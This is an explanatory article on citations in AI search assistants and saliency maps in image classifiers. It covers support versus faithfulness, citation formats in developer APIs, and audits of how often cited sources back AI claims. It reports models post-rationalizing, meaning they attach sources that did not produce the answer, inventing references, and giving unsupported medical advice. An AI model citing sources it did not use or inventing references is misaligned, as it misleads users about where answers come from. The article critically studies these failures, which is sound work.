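# Citations and Saliency Maps: Showing Users the Sources and Image Regions Behind AI Outputs

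## What citations and saliency maps are meant to show

Citations and saliency maps accompany an AI system's output so that people can check it. A citation is a marker that links a statement in a search assistant's or chatbot's answer to a source document or passage. A saliency map, or heat map, is a coloured overlay that scores each part of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. Classifiers of this kind sort images into categories, and include programs that read chest X-rays.

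Perplexity's AI search assistant uses citations in a typical way. According to the company's help page, it searches the web, summarizes the results, and adds numbered citations that link to the original sources so that users can verify the summary. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks such a system for the capital of Germany, and it answers that the capital is Berlin, with a small number after the sentence that links to a document.

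In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, so it labelled a husky on a snowy background "wolf", whatever the animal's colour or pose. Their display kept the patches of the picture that counted towards "wolf", which were patches of snow, and greyed out the rest. A typical saliency map would lay a strong colour over the same snow. Snow is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task.

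### The systems behind the displays

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, then picks one. It stores what it has learned about the world in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that relies only on its parameters can name the German capital, but it has no page to link to. Early versions of ChatGPT often supplied references anyway, and Wallat and colleagues recall that these included broken links and invented titles.

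Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents to work from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term for a system with two parts. A retriever compares the question with a large collection of passages and returns the closest few. A generator, which is a language model, then writes the answer with those passages in view. Their collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. The generator gives each next token the probability

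p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question, z is a retrieved passage and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The model's parameters shape this probability too, and the formula does not separate their share from the share of the passage. Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because their system could sometimes answer correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. For citations it creates a difficulty: a correct answer may stand next to a passage that contributed nothing to it.

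An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and picks a label from a fixed list. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a university computer vision course, gives the example of a colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel. From these 1.44 million numbers, a classifier computes a class score for each label. Because scores can be large, small or negative, the classifier then converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the lecture's worked example, a photograph of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly labels the photograph "car".

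Many saliency maps also start from the class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early map for deep image classifiers, based on how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Each map of this kind is specific to one image and one label, so the husky photograph has one map for "wolf" and a different one for "husky". A user who sees only a coloured overlay needs to know which label it is for.

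### Checking an output and explaining it

A user may look at a citation or a saliency map to find out whether the output is right or what produced it. For citations, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, phrase these two questions as "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Their example is a medical assistant that answers a question about drug interactions. The model may produce the answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. A pharmacist who opens the document will find the answer there but won't learn how the system arrived at it.

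*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system for tracing the evidence behind generated answers. The system separately scores whether the answer matches the known correct answer and whether the citations match the documents that hold the evidence. It then removes a document from the model's input to see whether the answer or the citations change. Removing or covering part of the input is called an ablation, and it tests only whether that part affected the output.

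Which question matters more depends on what the user has to decide. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Someone who looks up the capital of Germany for a quiz only needs that one answer to be right. A hospital choosing a classifier needs it to work on thousands of future scans, and the causes of the classifier's past outputs are evidence about how it will handle them.

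### Support, faithfulness and plausibility

A cited passage supports a statement if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement when "according to this passage" is put in front of it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out this test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Their example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the passage supports the statement.

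The test needs a complete statement, so if the system replies only "he was 25 years old", the reader must first work out who "he" is and when he was that age. The result also depends on what the reader already knows. A passage that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports the claim that "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs 558 minutes only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

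Rashkin and colleagues separate whether a source supports an answer from whether the answer is true and whether the source is good. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and a search assistant answers "Bonn" with a link to a page from 1985, when Bonn was the capital of West Germany. The page gives Bonn as the capital, so it supports the answer, but the answer is out of date.

A display is faithful if it shows what caused the output, whether or not the output is right. Plausibility is how convincing the display looks to a person. Research on explaining AI systems has long distinguished the two, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers blur the distinction. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the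 explanation. To show that a plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would be right to trust the outputs with more plausible highlights, even though the highlighted text would have nothing to do with the model's computation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model did.

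The Berlin answer shows that a citation can have support without being faithful. Wallat and colleagues imagine that the system has retrieved two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model draws its answer from the document about the capital and cites it, the citation has support and is faithful. But the model may produce "Berlin" from its parameters alone and then cite whichever document agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The document still supports the statement although it played no part in the answer, and the user sees the same text in both cases. A model that post-rationalizes can also cite the nightlife document, simply because it contains the word "Berlin". That citation has neither support nor faithfulness, but a reader who does not click on it cannot tell.

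A model can also cite a document that it drew on while composing an answer but that does not support the statement. Usage varies on whether such a citation counts as faithful. The formal definition that Wallat and colleagues propose requires the document both to influence the answer and to support the statement.

The wolf photograph shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. A map that highlights the snow is faithful because the snow did raise the score for "wolf". It is not plausible as a reason, because snow does not make an animal a wolf, and the map is useful because this mismatch exposes a bad classifier. It would do so even for a real wolf in snow, where the label would be counted as correct. If another method coloured the animal's ears and muzzle while the classifier still used the snow, the map would look sensible, and the user would trust a classifier that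 was detecting snow. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. They have in mind a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's real reasoning.

Plausible displays can also accompany wrong outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, for which Google's Inception classifier gave its highest probability, 0.32, to "electric guitar". Their display highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake is easy to understand. They remark that such an explanation raises trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, but this doesn't establish whether it should also raise trust in that particular label.

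An unfaithful citation may still be useful if the document supports the statement. For a single decision, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) ranks faithfulness below the chance to verify the output. The paper compares the case to a person who reaches an answer by intuition and works out a justification afterwards. The justification misreports how the person reached the answer, but other people can still use it to check the answer.

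That argument is sound as long as the user does the checking. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with legal and medical questions, where the documents are hard to read. Van Dort and Heuss point to people who rely on AI as a main source of information and lack the expertise to assess the documents. Such readers trust that the answer came from the cited document, and an unfaithful citation misleads them about that. Unfaithfulness can also affect later answers, because a system that answers from its parameters and looks for a citation afterwards may keep doing so when its parameters are out of date, even if it retrieves good documents.

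A third display of this kind is the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says the faithfulness of this reasoning depends on whether the steps capture the model's internal decision-making. Whether they do is also in question, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

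### What a user can check each display against

A citation points to a document outside the AI system. The document exists whether or not the model used it, and a reader can apply the "according to" test without knowing anything about language models. If the document passes and the reader has reason to trust it, they have grounds for believing the statement. If it fails, the statement may still be true, since a link to the nightlife document doesn't settle whether Berlin is the capital. Neither result shows the reader what caused the answer because, as van Dort and Heuss note, a model can produce identical text from a document and from its parameters.

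A saliency map highlights parts of a picture the user already has, so there is no outside text to compare it with. The user may be able to tell that the animal is a husky, but they need only the photograph for that. The overlay adds a claim about how the classifier reached its output, and the user can compare that claim only with their own idea of what should matter.

Whether a highlight is enough to check an AI's answer depends more on the task than on whether the highlight marks text or an image. Fok and Weld give two examples that use text. In the first, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the highlighted sentence says Ulm. If the source is trustworthy, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, a classifier has labelled a film review "positive", and the highlights mark praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to call the film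 terrible. The highlighted words may be what led the classifier to its label, but a reader who looks only at them will accept a wrong label. Like the highlights on the review, a saliency map on a photograph marks what influenced the classifier, which may or may not be enough to justify the label.

A map can still give a warning. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and its map highlights an artefact outside the lung, Fok and Weld say, the doctor should be concerned. But the diagnosis may still be correct, so rejecting it because of the map could be a mistake. If the doctor sets the diagnosis aside instead, they have to read the scan from the beginning and have saved no time. A map that stays inside the lung offers little reassurance, because a classifier can be wrong even when its reason is credible. All of this assumes that the map is faithful, which can only be checked by experimenting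 on the classifier, such as by covering the snow to see whether the score for "wolf" falls.

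## How a cited answer is produced and displayed

A search assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude adds steps to retrieval-augmented generation. It first turns the user's question into search queries. After the model writes an answer containing citation markers, software turns the markers into links. A failure at any step can leave the reader with a missing or misleading citation.

### From the question to the passages

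Some answers have no citations because the assistant never searched the web. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

When an assistant searches, it first rewrites the user's question, usually into something shorter. Amani and colleagues analysed conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The assistants often sent several queries in a row, adding dates, places and names as results came in. A shortened query can omit a condition that mattered to the user, and the answer may then cite good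 sources for a slightly different question.

Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, describe the retrieval step of an open-source system that answers biomedical questions. Its collection consists of 25.5 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A keyword search scores each abstract by the words it shares with the question. A semantic search converts the question and the abstract into long lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. The system divides each score by the highest score in the same search, so that neither exceeds 1, and combines them:

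score = α · keyword score + β · semantic score

The weights α and β add up to 1. A high α favours exact matches, such as the name of a drug, and a high β favours passages that express the same idea in other words. The ten highest-scoring abstracts go to the language model. Neither score measures whether an abstract answers the question, so a page about Berlin's nightlife can appear among the sources for a question about Germany's capital.

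The system also splits long documents, because its semantic search model accepts only 512 tokens at a time. A title and abstract together averaged 650 tokens, so Košprdić and colleagues cut the long ones at the sentence boundary nearest the 512th token. This keeps each sentence whole but can separate it from what it refers to. Suppose the first piece names a drug and the second begins "It halved the risk of stroke". A search for the drug may miss the second piece, and a reader who follows a citation to that piece alone won't know what "it" is.

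Web assistants depend on their search engines too. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. The model may also receive less than the search returned. With recent versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter the model's input. This saves tokens, but if the filter drops a relevant paragraph, the model can't use or cite it.

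### Writing and reading the markers

To cite a passage, the model needs a label for it. In OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, each source has an identifier and may have numbered lines. In one example, the first line of an employee handbook allows remote work up to three days a week. After a sentence based on the handbook, the model writes a marker made up of an opening symbol, the word "cite", the identifier, an optional line range and a closing symbol. Software then finds the marker and replaces it with a link.

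Developers choose how much text one citation covers. A citation to a whole document leaves the reader to find the right line. A line range is exact but harder for the model to produce, so OpenAI recommends citing blocks, such as a single paragraph, in most systems. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 research papers and found that 43% used citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs and 12% to sentences.

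The model writes a marker token by token, like the rest of its text, and can get it wrong. OpenAI expects more errors when the format is unfamiliar to the model or the task is complex. Its sample instructions tell the model not to invent identifiers, but its sample parsing program checks only that an identifier consists of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. An invented identifier in that format would pass, so the developer has to compare identifiers with the list of real sources. A malformed marker would stay in the text. Something similar seems to have happened in ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has been known since February 2025 to leave behind strings such as "turn0search0", which have the form of OpenAI's source identifiers.

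### When the system adds the citation

A system can produce a cited answer by having the model answer from its parameters, then searching for documents that match the answer. These documents were not in the model's input, so they cannot have produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design.

Another design retrieves the documents first, gives them to the model before it answers, and adds the citations in a separate step. The AI company Cohere does this by default. In the "accurate" mode described in its *RAG Citations*, the model finishes its answer and then links segments of it to documents. The documents could have shaped the answer, but even here Wallat and colleagues class citations from a separate step as unfaithful by design. That seems slightly too strong, because a citation added afterwards can by luck meet both conditions of their definition, influence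 and support, although the procedure doesn't show when this happens.

Systems often attach citations by comparing sentences in the answer with passages from the sources. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. One counts the words a sentence and a passage share, which is quick, but someone has to decide how much overlap is enough. The other uses a classifier trained to detect whether a passage entails a sentence. It is more accurate but works less well when a sentence needs several sources. For example, if one passage gave George Harrison's date of birth and another gave the release date of his album, neither alone would entail that he was 25 when the album came out.

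Some methods find the sources of a finished answer without comparing texts. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes systems that trace them through the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while producing each token) or through its attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Because these methods examine the computation itself, they could in principle show what the model used, but they require a second round of processing.

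The model can also write the answer and its citations together, as in Cohere's "fast" mode and the models that van Dort and Heuss tested. Their prompt told the model to add "[1]" right after information from the document, to answer without a citation if the document was irrelevant, and never to cite the document for information from elsewhere. The same computation produces the marker and the answer, so the marker could reflect what the model used. But nothing enforces the instruction, and Wallat and colleagues stress that this design doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Cohere describes its fast citations as appearing "at the exact moment the model uses" a piece of outside text. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because a marker's position shows only when the model wrote the marker.

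*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets with known correct citations, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On ALCE, a set of general questions, an advanced method that cites afterwards covered 75% of the correct citations, against 37% for one that cites while writing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% on a measure that combines precision and recall but covered 27% of the correct citations, while citing afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. The 94% score is hard to reconcile with 27% coverage, because the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words and a combined score of 94% requires a recall of at least 88%. Retrieval made a clearer difference, raising the combined score for citing while writing on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

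Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated for high-stakes uses. They measured whether a system found the right documents, but not whether the model had used them.

Qian and colleagues built a system that does much of its citing before it writes the final answer. The model answers the question from each useful passage separately. A classifier discards any sentence that the passage does not entail, and software labels the remaining sentences with the passage's number. The model then merges them with a checked first draft and keeps the labels. The model was given only one passage when it wrote each labelled sentence, which narrows down where the content came from, although it could also have come from the model's parameters.

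### Anthropic's citation format

Anthropic builds citations into its API, through which other companies' programs use its model, Claude. Before this was added, developers had to write prompts asking Claude to name its sources, and Anthropic (2025) noted that the results were often inconsistent. Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, gives an example in which the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks what colour the grass and sky are.

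Software first splits the document into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite in a plain text file. Character positions start at 0, and the end position is the one just after the last character. The first sentence has 19 characters plus the space after it, so it runs from 0 to 20. The second has 16 characters and runs from 20 to 36.

Claude receives these sentences with the question. It writes an answer with citations in an internal format, and software converts each citation into a location and a quotation. The program that sent the question gets the answer back in pieces. In Anthropic's sample response, the part about the grass and the sky looks like this:

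| Piece of the answer | Position in the document | Returned quotation |
|---|---|---|
| According to the document, | none | none |
| the grass is green | 0–20 | The grass is green. |
| and | none | none |
| the sky is blue | 20–36 | The sky is blue. |

Each citation also contains the document's number and title, so that an app can open the file and highlight the characters.

When Claude cites a source, it outputs a reference, and the software inserts the quoted text from the source. This guarantees that the quoted text exists at the stated place. Because the software supplies the text, Anthropic does not charge for it as model output. For a PDF, the reference gives only a page number. Claude cannot cite images, or scanned pages that have no extractable text.

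The design does not guarantee that the quotation supports the claim. If Claude attached characters 20 to 36 to "the grass is green", the software would return a genuine quotation about the sky. Some claims may also lack a citation. When developers use the feature to extract facts from a document, one per line, Anthropic tells them to check that each has a value and a citation because "The API doesn't guarantee either." Claude also reads some text that it cannot cite, such as background notes that a developer adds to a document, so readers cannot trace a claim back to those notes.

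The citation mechanism shows only which sentences Claude referred to, although Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the citations refer to the exact sentences Claude "uses to generate responses".

For web pages, Anthropic limits the quotation to 150 characters, which may be too short to confirm the claim. In Anthropic's example, Claude answers that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation, from Wikipedia, gives the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader has to open the page to check the birthplace.

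For web searches, OpenAI returns the page's address and title, along with character positions in the answer. An app can use these positions to show which sentence of the answer a link belongs to, but not which passage of the page to read. When developers supply their own documents to Claude through Anthropic's *Search results* feature, the citation shows whatever source name and title they gave.

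### What the reader sees

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, catalogued how nine assistants displayed references in July 2025. All nine put clickable references in the text. Five used bare numerals. xAI numbers Grok's links from 1 and reuses a source's number when it is cited again. A numeral takes up little room, but the reader has to interact with it to learn anything about the source. Seven assistants used icons, and seven showed some text about the source, which lets a reader see at a glance whether the source is a newspaper or a forum.

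In seven of the nine, readers could also hover over a reference to preview it. A hover card can show a title, a web address and a short excerpt without making readers lose their place in the answer. The excerpt helps most when it contains the words that support the claim, but the Shannon excerpt contained only half of them.

Highlighting directs the reader to the exact words cited. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a research interface for questions about scientific papers, cards beside the answer list claims from the papers. Cards with claims that match the answer are teal, and when the user selects part of the answer, a yellow bar marks its match. Another bar shows how many of the papers' relevant claims the answer includes, whereas ordinary citations don't show what an answer left out.

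Many assistants add a separate list of sources. Of the nine assistants, six used a sidebar, five put a list at the foot of the answer, and two put one at the top. These lists may not match the sources cited in the answer. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting. Claude showed these references before the answer, so they may simply have been search results.

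*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) sorts displays by whether readers can see source details without taking any action and how close those details are to the citation. A list that stays folded until the reader clicks is neither visible nor close. Cards at the end of the answer are visible but far from the sentences they belong to. Hover cards appear close to the citation but stay hidden until the reader hovers over it. A sidebar that lines up each card with its citation is both visible and close, but it takes up part of the screen.

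None of these layouts shows readers which statements most need checking. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT and NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, for this reason. Both link statements to files in a side panel, and they give doubtful statements the same kind of link as sound ones.

### How many sources assistants retrieve and cite

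Most of the pages that an assistant retrieves never appear in its answer as citations. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted the search results for each prompt and the share of all results that the answers cited:

| Assistant | Queries per prompt | Results per prompt | Pages cited per answer | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
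| Claude | 1.8 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

The share of results a model cites can vary with how the model is used. When the researchers sent their 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of its results, compared with 1.8% in the Grok app. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7% and GPT-5.3-chat 10.6%. The Grok app's instructions to the model may explain part of the gap, but the prompts and model versions also differed.

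The model supplied about 5% or fewer of the cited addresses itself, and the rest came from the search results. Between 1% and 2% of cited addresses were hallucinated, including some taken from search results.

An assistant can reasonably cite only a small share of the pages it retrieves, because searches return duplicates and irrelevant pages. Leaving a page out becomes a problem when the answer draws on it. Amani and colleagues broke answers down into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that a reader could check separately, and used a language model to look for pages that supported each one. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 93% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. A match does not prove that the assistant took the claim from the page, but readers had no link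 to a page that supported the claim.

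## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A link helps a reader check a statement only if the linked page supports it. Published estimates of how often this is the case range from under 40% to about 90%. Part of the spread comes from differences in how researchers count, and the systems and questions also differ between studies.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but low precision, because most of the pages would be irrelevant. A system that wrote ten sentences and gave only one citation, which fully supported its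 sentence, would have 100% precision and 10% recall.

Suppose an answer contains four statements and six citations:

| Statement | Its citations | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| First | [1] backs all of it; [2] is irrelevant | Yes |
| Second | [3] backs one half; [4] backs the other half | Yes |
| Third | [5] backs all of it | Yes |
| Fourth | [6] is irrelevant | No |

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations (1, 3, 4 and 5) count as supporting, so precision is 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision into a single score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 71% here.

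The second statement illustrates partial support. Suppose it is that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and each of its two citations supports one of those benefits. Both citations count toward precision because they support the whole statement only when combined. If a third citation supported the whole statement by itself, the two partial ones would count against precision.

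Annotators used the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues to judge whether a statement was supported. Every statement about the outside world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Liu and colleagues simplified the task by treating each sentence as one statement, but a sentence such as "Cups can be made of glass[1] or plastic[2]" contains two claims. When a single marker follows two claims, it is often unclear whether it covers both.

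In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search assistants: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and cited a NASA page, but that page reported only that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet for the first time. Precision was lower where people found the answers more helpful. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied text from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

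### Checking claims automatically

Judging support by hand is slow, so larger studies use language models for most of it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) took this approach to the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google, and 7,583 (13.7%) returned an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions.

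A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, first split each overview into atomic claims. One overview said that ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes would broadcast the 2026 NFL Draft. The model wrote a separate claim for each channel except ESPN, and each claim named the event so that it made sense by itself. Leaving something out, as the model did with ESPN, was the most common mistake at this step.

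The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars are due to end around 10:30 p.m. | The end time for 2025 and the usual length of the show | 4.4% |
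| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The mission loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims labeled clear or vague as supported. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% had neither label. Contradictions and conflicts between sources made up 4.1% of all claims, and the retrieved text did not address another 7.0%. These two figures add up to slightly more than 11.0% because of rounding.

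To test the first step, two annotators checked the claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims broke the rules for a good claim, but the model missed 273 facts, so it captured about 83% of what the overviews stated. The 11.0% figure covers only the claims it captured.

For the second step, the annotators labelled 100 claims, 20 for each label the model had given, and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two, one labelled "clear" and one "vague", the model had overrated the support. Clear claims are by far the most common, so an error rate of one in 20 among them has more effect on overall accuracy. After weighting each label by its frequency, Xu and colleagues put the checker's accuracy at 95.6%. But 20 verdicts are a small sample for 82,933 clear claims. The annotators also worked from the pages that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support that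 it overlooked on other pages.

### How firm the 11% figure is

Some of the claims counted as unsupported probably did have support, because the researchers could not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. These pages made up about 14% of the cited links. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

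Live information caused a second problem. The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, mostly because people had searched for the weather. Google's temperatures and forecasts may have been right when the overview appeared, but the cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

The method is also lenient because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A reader who follows only the link beside a claim may find no support there. Amani and colleagues studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that the citations immediately after a claim supported 30–46% of claims. Many others were supported only by a citation elsewhere in the same answer, and at least 15–20% had no support in any page the assistant had retrieved.

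Every claim had support in 41.9% of the overviews, while fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%. Health had the highest support rate, at 94.8%, but that rests on only 74 overviews. Sports accounted for half of the queries, so the overall rate reflects questions about fixtures and scores more than medical advice.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that source quality and claim support are largely independent. They scored websites from 0 to 1 using expert and crowd ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407. They report no correlation, but their averages by topic fit this conclusion. The sites cited in overviews had a mean score of 0.77 for science and 0.63 for technology. Support was 92% for science and 89% for technology after they removed queries about live information. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper reported the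 claim.

### Medical questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much lower support in the same Google product. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations, and received an overview for 96.4% of them. They checked the statements in the overviews with HallOumi, a classifier that decides whether a document supports a sentence.

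The overviews contained 24,060 statements. About half had citations that the researchers could test, and HallOumi classified 47.1% of these as supported. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without a citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements that cited some pages the researchers could not open and were not supported by the pages they could open.

HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that the coders accepted. After correcting for these errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the tested statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Counting uncited factual statements as failures, as citation recall does, lowers the corrected estimate to roughly 40%.

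One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Overviews with no sources were also more common for high-risk questions, appearing for 17.6% of them compared with 6.4% of low-risk questions. The gap was smaller with shorter questions, so the length of the benchmark's questions explains some of it.

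The study also tested whether well-supported overviews gave better medical answers. GPT-4.1 scored each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. These scores were almost uncorrelated with the share of supported statements (r = 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. One possible reason is that Google's model wrote much of the advice from its parameters and drew little from the cited sources.

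Amani and colleagues did find a difference when they compared individual claims. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no retrieved page did. Both results can be true, because a supported claim may be more likely to be accurate while the medical score of a whole answer depends heavily on what it leaves out. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the medical overviews lost.

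### News articles

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a different skill, identifying the article an excerpt came from, in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

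Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Some tools linked to a copy of the article on Yahoo News or AOL, where a reader could confirm the text but might credit the wrong publisher.

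The 60% figure is often useful as a warning, but it doesn't mean that 60% of citations in ordinary answers are wrong. Few people ask an assistant to trace an excerpt. The test also counted wrong identifications, whereas the audits of AI Overviews checked whether a page supported a claim. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, which made correct answers harder to produce, although Columbia Journalism Review reasonably expected the tools to indicate when they could not find an article. The researchers ran each query once, on products that are now almost two years old.

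### Why the rates differ

The two audits of AI Overviews were done only a few months apart, yet one found 11% of claims unsupported and the other found 53% of cited statements unsupported before correction.

The two studies used very different questions. HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, while only 28% of the overviews in the earlier audit answered queries of six words or more. But complexity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because support within the medical study fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

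The proportion of statements found to be supported also depends on the checker. On the sample that people also coded, HallOumi classified 54% of statements as supported, while the people classified 67% as supported. Agnoli and colleagues mention another evaluation of AI Overviews, by HallOumi's developer, in which the same classifier classified 67% as supported. That is still well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues obtained with Grok.

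How a study counts partial support can greatly change its result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations to real publications and clinical trials. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. The support rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. The result also depended on the judge, as a second language model found that the source did not support the claim in 10.6% of cases.

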